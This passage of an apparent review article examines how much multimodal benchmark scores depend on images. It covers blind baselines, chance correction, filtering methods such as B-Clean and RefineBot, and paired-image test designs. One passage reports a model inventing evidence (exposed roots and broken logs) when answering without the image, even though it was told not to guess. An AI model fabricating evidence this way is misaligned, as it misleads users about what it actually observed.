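| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 40 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28 | 63 | 45 |
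| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36 | 55 | 35 |

The mirage scores average 63 percent and the corrected shares 47 percent, so chance explains a good part of the mirage average, but not most of it. Models can still get about half of their above-chance score without any images, which means the test measures a lot besides vision.

Two of the nine results contradict the claim about every model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy is lower than its image gain on both MicroVQA (32 against 37) and MedXpertQA-MM (38 against 40). The counts may be attached to the wrong models, because swapping GPT-5.1's counts with Gemini 3 Pro's removes both contradictions. The swap would hardly change the averages (63 and 46 percent), but the separate figures for these two models are uncertain.

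The corrected share also depends on the chance level used. The 12.2 percent given earlier for MMMU-Pro is the chance level for a version with more options. If Asadi and colleagues had used that version, the three corrected shares would be 56, 67 and 47 percent instead of 45, 57 and 35.

### When chance is the wrong baseline

A model can sometimes beat random guessing without any information about the image. *NeuroQA* (2026) tests models on questions about three-dimensional brain scans. Random answers to its yes/no and multiple-choice questions would score 39.5 percent, while always giving the most common answer for each question template scores 49.4 percent. If a blind model had learned only these frequencies, a tester who subtracted 39.5 from its score would wrongly conclude that it knew something about the individual questions. Subtracting 49.4 would avoid that mistake. None of the models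 in the main comparison scored above 49.4 percent with the scans, so there was no visual part of the score to measure.

On some benchmarks, models score at about chance when they aren't given the images. On the closed questions in *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, five models tested this way averaged within 0.002 of the random baseline of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Open-ended questions avoid most of the problem because a random answer is almost never right. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested six open models on open-ended questions about 540 images. Without the images, accuracy was between 1 and 9 percent. Adding the images raised it by 16 to 45 points, depending on the model. (Refusals would count as wrong here, so the blind scores may understate what the models could have guessed.)

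Even when there is no chance level to remove, the mirage score mixes a model's use of text with the quality of its vision. On the hardest of Singla and colleagues' question sets, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0 percent with the images and 3.9 percent without, while Phi-4 Multimodal scored 10.0 and 3.0 percent. Their mirage scores are 9 and 30 percent. Phi-4's mirage score is about three times as high because it did much worse with the images. Without them, it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Qwen.

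A high mirage score on open-ended questions is harder to explain away. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on open-ended questions from the training set ViRL39K without the images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both models scored zero without images on a task that required the coordinates of a named point in a plot.

Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues used, from chest X-rays to documents, the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points, a difference that an average can hide. They also report that, without the image, 46 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of five commercial models. This percentage rises with the number of models tested. On four-option questions, at least one of five models guessing independently would be right 76 percent of the time.

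### How to ask without an image

Blind accuracy depends on what the tester tells the model about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues removed the images but left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including references to "the provided image" and an instruction to select exactly one answer. They compared this with a prompt that also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the guess prompt on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the unchanged prompt did better in 23, the guess prompt did better in 5, and they tied in 2.

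Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, and that it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if it had an image. This is possible, but the experiment covers one model, and the sentences added to the prompt also ask for a written reason and conflict with the instruction to answer from the image. Comparing several wordings of each prompt would show whether the difference comes from telling the model that the image is missing or from these other changes.

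A tester who uses only a guess prompt may underestimate how much of the score a model can get from the text alone. Yet prompts that tell the model the image is missing are common. The one in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) begins "No image is available" and asks only for the letter of an option.

The unchanged prompt is better for estimating how much the image affects a particular score, because only the image differs between the two runs. Trying several prompts and keeping the highest blind score is a reasonable way to estimate the most a model could score from the text alone. That score is still only a lower limit on the maximum, as the text-only model trained on ReXVQA showed.

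### Replacing the image with a caption

In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a caption condition, which gives the model less than the image but more than nothing. They ran eight open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each model received the image, a caption of the image, no image, a white image or random noise. InternVL3-14B wrote all the captions, and another language model judged the answers.

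Their three measures are:

Visual Dependence = (*S* − *B*) / *S*

Caption Substitution = (*S* − accuracy with the caption) / *S*

Modality Differential = (*g*ᵢ − *g*_c) / (|*g*ᵢ| + |*g*_c|)

Visual Dependence is 1 minus the mirage score, so it has the same problem with chance. Caption Substitution is easy to misread, because a high value means the caption is a poor substitute. In the Modality Differential, *g*ᵢ and *g*_c are the gains from the image and the caption over the average of the three conditions without visual information. Fu and colleagues calculate the differential for each question and then average the results. It runs from −1, where only the caption helps, to +1, where only the image does. A value near 0 can mean that both help equally or that neither helps.

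In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that many benchmarks barely need the image, but another model had to use the image to write the caption. On CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph shows, average accuracy fell from 78.6 to 9.5 percent without an image, yet captions worked about as well as images. The answers clearly depended on visual information that was easy to put into words.

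A caption can also omit or distort information needed to answer the question. One of their examples asks for the shape of a small yellow object that is partly hidden behind another. The caption says that it "appears cylindrical or rounded", and the model answers that it is a cylinder. With the image, the model correctly answers "cube". The smallest models have the opposite problem, because the captions come from a larger model that may have better vision. A caption can then raise accuracy even when the question depends entirely on the image.

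Visual Dependence varied widely between benchmarks. It was 98 percent on RefCOCO, which asks for a description of a marked region, and 57 percent on CLEVR, which asks about simple geometric scenes. On MMMU it was 8 percent, with average accuracies of 46.5 percent with the image and 42.7 percent without. The RealWorldQA result of −11 percent means little because average accuracy was about 6 percent with or without the image. RealWorldQA normally offers answer options, so a score this far below chance probably reflects a problem with the questions or the scoring.

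### Do larger models depend less on the image?

Fu and colleagues conclude that Visual Dependence falls as models get larger. It averaged 73 to 74 percent across the nine benchmarks for the models with 1 or 2 billion parameters and 68 to 70 percent for those with 30 billion. They suggest that a larger language model can answer more questions from what it learned in training.

The decline is small, and three of the nine benchmarks had average accuracies below 10 percent, where a few answers can change the ratio a lot. MMMU should be a good benchmark for seeing the proposed effect because its questions draw on college-level knowledge. The blind accuracies and gains in this table are calculated from the sighted accuracies and Visual Dependence that Fu and colleagues report for MMMU.

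| Model | Sighted (%) | Blind (%) | Image gain (points) | Visual Dependence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 34.4 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4 | 49.0 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.3 | 35.2 | −7.9 | −28.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6 | 49.7 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 45.3 | 47.6 | −2.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.8 | 36.5 | 8.3 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 21.1 |
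| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.0 | 46.5 | 11.5 | 19.9 |

In every family in the table, the largest model had a higher blind accuracy than the smallest, which supports the idea that larger models know more of the answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 52.3 percent on MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images. But the largest model in each family also had a higher Visual Dependence than the smallest. Knowing more didn't make the images less useful here, so the decline in the overall average must come from other benchmarks.

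A better language model can increase the image gain by making better use of what it gets from the image. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems without the diagrams. On new problems, its accuracy rose from 17.5 to 31.2 percent with the diagrams but only from 6.8 to 11.2 percent without them, so the image gain almost doubled, from 10.7 to 20.0 points. A larger image gain therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's visual perception has improved.

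### HumanVQA

Published in November 2026, *HumanVQA* gives a very different picture from the 70 to 80 percent that Asadi and colleagues report. Its 960 questions come from ten benchmarks, most of which test perception of details, positions and relations. The researchers reduced every question to two options, the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one, so the chance level is 50 percent. They tested 20 models with and without the images, including these seven:

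| Model | Sighted (%) | Blind (%) | Image gain (points) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 93.5 | 55.2 | 38.3 | 59 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 88.4 | 54.3 | 34.1 | 61 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3 | 54.2 | 34.1 | 61 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.0 | 59.6 | 27.4 | 69 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.4 | 56.0 | 27.4 | 67 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.1 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 76 | 21 |
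| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.9 | 51.4 | 17.5 | 75 | 7 |

GPT-6-Luna kept 61 percent of its accuracy without the images, which would put it at the low end of Asadi and colleagues' range. But answering by coin flip would score nearly as high as the model did without the images. The corrected share is 11 percent, and with 960 questions, sampling error in the blind score alone gives a range of about 3 to 20 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a higher mirage score than GPT-6-Luna but a lower corrected share, so the two measures would rank the models in opposite orders.

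These results don't contradict those of Asadi and colleagues, because the questions differ. A model can often work out the likely diagnosis from a patient's history, but it needs the image to tell which of two cups is on the left. How much of a score needs the image therefore depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. Model size has no consistent effect in the table. The larger Qwen model gained more from the images than the smaller one, but the two LLaVA models gained the same amount.

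A question can require the image without requiring its fine detail. Cutting Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens from a maximum of 1,280 to 16 lowered its accuracy from 87.5 to 76.1 percent. The model kept about two thirds of its gain over the blind score, even though 16 tokens can carry little fine detail.

Similarly, the 100 participants in the main online study scored 66.9 percent when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. They scored 81.0 percent when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. The glimpse was enough for more than half of their above-chance accuracy. The viewing conditions also affect how models compare with people, since 13 of the 20 models beat the human score after a glimpse but only 6 beat the score with unlimited viewing.

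### A correct guess may also be a correct observation

Even the corrected share doesn't show what a model used when it had the image. Suppose a model correctly guesses that a refrigerator is white without seeing the photograph, then answers "white" again when given the photograph. It may have repeated its guess or used the color in the photograph. The blind result shows that the model didn't need the image to get this question right, but not that it ignored the image when it was available.

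Because of lucky guesses, a model often gets a question right without the image even though it used the image when it had it. On a two-option test, a model that reads every image perfectly and guesses when there is none would score 100 percent with the images and 50 percent without them. Half of its correct answers would stay correct without the images, although it had used the image for every one of them. For the same reason, Ben-Levi and colleagues treat their comparison of answers with and without the image only as a proxy for whether a model used the image, which can't be determined from the output alone.

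The image gain also doesn't show how often the image hurts. Let *b* be the share of questions that a model gets right only with the image and *c* the share that it gets right only without it. The questions it gets right both times cancel out, so *S* − *B* = *b* − *c*. A gain of 10 points could mean that the images helped on 10 percent of the questions and never hurt, or that they helped on 25 percent and hurt on 15 percent. InternVL3.5's negative gains on MMMU show that images can hurt on more questions than they help. Testers should therefore report how many questions fall into each group, and repeat both runs if the model's answers vary by chance.

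Ahmed and colleagues' definitions help to separate the benchmark from the model. The information that an image adds about the correct answer, once the question is known, is a property of the data. It is low if most refrigerators in the photographs are white. They define a model's grounding as the average change in its answer probabilities when another image that could accompany the same question replaces the original:

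*G* = average of KL[*p*(answer | *Q*, *V*) ‖ *p*(answer | *Q*, *V*′)]

Here *V* and *V*′ are the two images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Zhang used to measure the effect of blurring. *G* is zero only if the model's probabilities never change with the image. A model can have a high *G* even on questions that are easy to guess. If most of the refrigerators are white, its blind accuracy would be high, but it could still use the photograph and answer "black" when shown a black refrigerator. A tester has to include some black refrigerators to find out whether it does.

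## Building and cleaning tests so that the image is needed

Benchmark builders can make a test require the image by deleting the questions that models answer without it, or by writing questions whose answer changes with the image. Deleting takes less work because the benchmark already exists, but it can remove good questions and leave an unrepresentative set.

### Deleting what text-only models can answer

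The best-known filtered benchmark is MMMU-Pro, for which Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave the questions from MMMU to four text-only models. Each model tried every question ten times and had to answer even if it wrote that it needed the image. One question asks for the five stages of a viral infection labelled in a figure. Llama-3-70B wrote that it couldn't see the figure, but correctly chose the option that listed the stages in the standard order.

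Yue and colleagues dropped a question if at least three of four models got it right more than five times. They drew 1,800 questions from the rest, and experts removed 70 of these because they had no clear connection to their images.

The ten attempts make it less likely that lucky guesses will remove a good question. If all 40 answers to a four-option question were independent random guesses, the rule would drop it about once in 33,000 times. But if each of the four models made one random guess and repeated it ten times, the rule would drop 5 percent of good questions.

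Experts, with help from GPT-4o, also raised the usual number of options from four to ten, which lowered the chance level from 24.9 to 12.8 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy with the images fell from 64.7 to 54.0 percent. Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of that drop. A model that knew 53 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 64.7 percent when chance is 24.9 percent and 59.0 percent when it is 12.8 percent. The other 5 points probably come from wrong options that are harder to rule out.

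Another version of MMMU-Pro puts the question and options into a screenshot or photo, so the model receives no separate text. This forces a model to read the text in the image, but not to use the figure. A model that reads the infection question off a screenshot can still pick the standard order without using the figure. To check for that, a tester would have to blank out the figure and leave the text.

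A filter also ages. The much newer GLM-5.2 scored well above chance on MMMU-Pro without images.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a filter for 43 benchmarks. The filter drops a question if a group of open models averages at least two thirds of the available score without the image, or if every model tested gets full marks with the image. Together, the two rules removed 30 percent of the 386,324 questions. They removed 78 percent of the questions in ScienceQA, but none from 14 of the other benchmarks.

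### Deleting what any model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images, under the unchanged prompt. The tester deletes every question that at least one model got right, then gives the models the images and compares them on the remaining questions. An optional step, which Asadi and colleagues left out here, also deletes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark.

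They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

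Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that guessable questions had distorted the original rankings. The swaps are weak evidence, because the new gaps are only about 10 questions on MedXpertQA-MM and 5 on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full MMMU-Pro, and the loss of that lead is stronger evidence.

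The cleaned MMMU-Pro scores are also good evidence that these models use images. All three had got every remaining question wrong without the image, but got 67 to 73 percent right with it.

B-Clean deleted 74 to 77 percent of questions, and lucky guesses account for much of that. If three models guess independently among *n* options, a question survives only if all three miss, which has a probability of (1 − 1/*n*)³. Random guessing alone would remove 58 percent of four-option questions and 49 percent of five-option questions, including questions that nobody could answer without the image. Each added model increases the loss, and ten random guessers would leave only 6 percent of a four-option benchmark.

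On MicroVQA, the sets of questions that the three models answered correctly without images overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Given each model's accuracy without images, 219 questions would have remained after filtering if the models' correct answers had been independent, and 240 actually did. The filtering therefore didn't isolate one clear set of questions that can be answered without the image, and adding a fourth model would probably have removed many more. The overlap was larger on the other two benchmarks.

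Deleting good questions wastes experts' work. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts spent 30 to 40 minutes writing each question, or roughly 600 hours for the whole benchmark. B-Clean discarded 77 percent of those questions.

### Why cleaned scores can fall below chance

GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing on the cleaned MicroVQA when given the images. It got 37 questions right, or 15.4 percent. Random answers would get about 48 right (20 percent) if every question had five options, or about 53 at the 22.0 percent baseline that Burgess and colleagues give, which implies that some questions have fewer options. The two Gemini models did about as well as guessing.

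B-Clean keeps the questions that models get wrong without the image, and models are especially likely to get a question wrong if its text points to a wrong answer. We therefore can't conclude that these models get nothing from microscope images.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, and the text of 500 gives no hint. In the other 500, the text leads every model to the same answer, which is right for 400 questions and wrong for 100. Cleaning with three models leaves about 211 of the questions without a hint, all 100 misleading questions and none of the 400 helpful ones. This raises the share of misleading questions from 10 to 32 percent. A model that ignored the images and guessed afresh on the questions without a hint would score about 17 percent, well below the 25 percent chance level. One of the three cleaning models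 would score zero if it repeated its earlier guesses, because B-Clean has deleted every question it got right.

Suppose a test asks about the colors of refrigerators, and models without the photograph always say "white". Removing the questions they answer correctly would delete all the white refrigerators and keep the black and red ones. Every remaining question would require a model to override its default guess, which is harder than recognizing refrigerator colors in general. The cleaned test would also have a new shortcut, which is to answer anything but white.

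Asadi and colleagues recommend using cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Even that comparison partly measures how well each model resists misleading text. A more neutral filter would delete a question whenever models keep giving the same answer without the image, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the invented benchmark, this would remove all 500 questions with a hint and leave nearly all the others.

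### Repeating the blind trials

A model that answers a question correctly once without the image may have been lucky, or the text may have given the answer away. Asking the question several times helps to tell which.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The models answered in their own words. People scored 93.1 percent, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.6 percent over three attempts (2.4 percent on image questions and 11.7 percent on video questions).

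The model answered 67 of the 522 questions correctly at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. Deleting every question it ever got right would remove all 67, most of them needlessly. Its average accuracy of 6.6 percent implies that it got about 35 questions right once and 28 twice. Flipping a coin three times on each of 75 two-choice questions would give about 28 right once, 28 right twice and 9 right all three times, so even the 4 may be luck. When asked whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat, the model correctly said "behind" on its first attempt and changed its answer on the next two.

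The blind score might have been higher with a different prompt, because Guo and colleagues told the model not to guess and to say when it lacked information. It still made up evidence for some answers. For example, when asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, it described exposed roots and broken logs.

Three attempts are too few to filter two-way questions reliably, since random guessing gets all three right one time in eight. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for multiple-choice questions about law. The researchers withheld the question and gave a model only the four options eight times, shuffling their order. They rejected a question if the model picked the right option at least five times, which random guessing does 2.7 percent of the time. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while random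 guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one.

The same rule would work if the image were withheld instead of the question. With three models and four-option questions, it would delete about 8 percent of the questions because of random guessing, compared with 58 percent under B-Clean.

Repeated trials don't remove the selection effect, because misleading questions still pass. A question that a model never gets right in eight trials may be misleading, but random guessing produces that result 10 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence against any one question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* recommends checking whether the whole benchmark has more of these questions than guessing would produce. It also uses one model to select the questions and others to report blind scores, so that a model's lucky or unlucky guesses during selection don't affect its own score.

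### Rewriting questions and training the filter

Burgess and colleagues tried to repair MicroVQA's questions instead of deleting them. They first had a language model turn the experts' long questions and answers into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 93 percent on these questions without the images, often by ruling out options that were vague or biologically implausible.

They then improved the format and built a system called RefineBot. One language model answers a question and describes the strategy it used, such as ruling out an option from general knowledge. Another model rewrites the question and its wrong options to defeat that strategy, and a third checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The cycle repeats until the first model answers incorrectly or the system reaches a limit. The expert who wrote the question checks the final version.

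RefineBot's rewriting of questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7 to 46.8 percent, a relative drop of 41 percent. GPT-4o had taken part in the rewriting, and the drop was 35 to 38 percent for three models that were from other families or had not taken part. RefineBot also stops rewriting a question when a model fails it, which may favor misleading questions, as B-Clean does. The rewriting did not remove every clue, since GPT-5.1 later scored 44 percent on MicroVQA without images.

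A trained filter can find patterns that models don't exploit when they first see a benchmark. VAD-R, built by He and Chen with such a filter, tests whether models decline questions that a photograph can't answer. The filter was the kind of network they had used to find traces in other benchmarks. They used it to delete the questions whose wording best revealed whether they were answerable, which cut the set from 30,386 questions to 8,357. Another model checked the unanswerable questions against the photographs and rejected more than three quarters of them. The final set has 1,852 questions.

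Networks trained on only the questions or only the photographs from VAD-R could no longer beat the 50 percent chance level. However, the filter and the final check of the questions both relied on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the check was not fully independent of the filter, and a different model might still find clues. The photographs are unedited, so they contain no blanked-out table cells or similar traces for a model to exploit.

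### Pairing each question with two images

A test builder can pair two images that have different answers to the same question. For example, "Is there a refrigerator?" could come with one kitchen that has a refrigerator and one that doesn't. A model gets credit only if it is right about both images. This makes text clues useless, so the builder doesn't have to delete the questions that contain them.

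A model that gives the same answer for both images always gets one wrong, so it scores zero. A model that ignores the images and says yes at random with probability *p* will say yes for the first kitchen and no for the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 25 percent, when *p* is one half, so on average no model can beat 25 percent on yes/no pairs without using the images. This limit holds whether the model guesses from the wording, from common sense or from having memorized the question, because the text is identical for both images.

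*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, 181 of which people had edited to change an answer. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V did this 31.4 percent of the time, and the other 14 models all scored below 16 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent if every question had two versions of its image, but some have more, so the actual chance score is lower.

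*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a set of 150 pairs of photographs that look different to people but that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, represents as similar. In one pair, a dog faces left in one photograph and right in the other.

*NaturalBench* (2024) adds a second question with the opposite pattern of answers:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | No |
| Question 2 | No | Yes |

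A test can ask the same two yes/no questions about two images, chosen so that the correct answer changes when either the question or the image changes. A model that ignores either the image or the question will repeat an answer where it should change, so it can't get all four answers right. Random guessing gets all four right about 6 percent of the time.

The researchers tested this design by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, without images, on half of each benchmark and testing it on the other half. It did much better than chance on six earlier benchmarks, sometimes matching a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 that had the images, but stayed at chance on NaturalBench. GPT-4o, given the images, scored more than 50 points below people on NaturalBench, where people scored above 90 percent. The researchers also found that filtering had left MMStar with "yes" as the right answer three times as often as "no".

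Recent scores on these benchmarks are much higher, but they may be calculated differently. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, report 77.67 percent on MMVP for Qwen3.5-4B. That matches 233 of 300 questions but not a whole number of the 150 pairs, so it seems to be the share of single questions answered correctly. The 67 wrong answers could fall in anywhere from 34 to 67 pairs, so the share of pairs with both answers right could be anywhere from 55 to 77 percent. The same model's 70.4 percent on HallusionBench probably can't be compared with GPT-4V's 31.4 percent either.

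Bias toward one answer also lowers a model's pair score, even if the model can tell the two images apart. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for the kitchen with a refrigerator and 0.60 for the one without, it answers yes both times and gets no credit, although "Yes" was more probable for the correct image. A tester with access to the probabilities can also count how often this happens. A model that ignores the images would get 50 percent on that measure, whatever its bias.

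### What edited images cost

Similar photographs with different answers can be hard to find, so some benchmark builders edit one image to make the other. For CWBench, Sun and colleagues had one model choose a wrong option that a small edit could make true, an image editor make the change, and another model check the result. Of 5,079 candidate pairs, 2,959 (58 percent) remained, and 594 of those form the test set. The last column below shows the pair score expected if success on one image were unrelated to success on the other, calculated by multiplying the two single-image accuracies.

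| Model | Original image (%) | Edited image (%) | Both right (%) | Both right if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4 | 79.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.1 | 79.3 | 57.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.0 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 49.2 |

The pair scores are almost exactly what we would expect if a model's success on one image were unrelated to its success on the other. This is a little surprising, because some pairs should be easier than others, which would make a model more likely to get both images right or both wrong. If models sometimes give the same answer to both images, they get exactly one right, which would have the opposite effect, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Sun and colleagues instead argue that the pair scores are far below what the single-image accuracies suggest.

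Every model in the table scored higher on the edited images, DeepSeek-V4.1 by 25 points. The instructions for choosing edits ruled out tiny details, so the edited feature may be easier to see. The editing may also have left traces that draw attention to the right place. A score on edited images alone could therefore overstate how well a model reads ordinary photographs.

As a control, Sun and colleagues asked about something the edit hadn't changed. Kimi-K3 scored 62.1 percent on those pairs, only 12 points higher than on the main pairs, so much of its shortfall seems to come from ordinary mistakes rather than from overlooking the edit.

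Pairs of real photographs avoid editing traces but differ in many other ways, so a model's failure is harder to explain. Suitable pairs also take work to find. NaturalBench began with about 2,000 pairs from one photo collection and discarded around 800 because a single caption could describe both images.

### What open answers cost

Asking for a written answer removes the clues in the options and most lucky guesses. Singla and colleagues collected questions from 21 existing benchmarks, and six open models answered 40 to 69 percent of the original versions correctly with the image but only 5 to 9 percent without it. These versions had not been rewritten to depend more on the image, so the written-answer format may explain much of the gap.

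It doesn't help much when the question offers two choices, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind a boat. Test builders can avoid such questions or put them in pairs.

The main difficulty is establishing and scoring the right answers. When Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions and answers from the images alone, human reviewers corrected 42.8 percent of the answers, compared with 12 to 22 percent for questions based partly on existing ones. The questions that depended most on the image therefore needed the most human correction.

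Guo and colleagues had people write everything, and only 522 of the 3,466 questions passed all three rounds of review. Many failed because reviewers couldn't agree on one answer, and others because they tested only plain perception, which the benchmark deliberately excludes. Claude Opus 5 scored the models' answers against a list of required facts, without seeing the images. Judges from two other companies agreed with it on more than 95 percent of answers, so the choice of judge made little difference. But if a reference answer is wrong, all three judges will score against the same error.

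### What private test sets cost

Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks. A private benchmark prevents models from memorizing its questions if the owner can also keep those questions out of training data after sending them to a company's model.

Keeping test questions private doesn't remove the patterns they share with public ones. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on public ReXVQA questions, and it beat the other models even on the private part of the benchmark. A private test needs its own text-only baseline, ideally from a model trained on similar questions.

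When a test is private, outsiders can't run that baseline or check the labels. Researchers found the wrong labels in POPE only because its images and questions were public. The owner of a private test can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of questions, giving independent auditors access to the rest, and reporting blind and paired scores for every model. The owner then has to replace the published sample, since later models may train on it.
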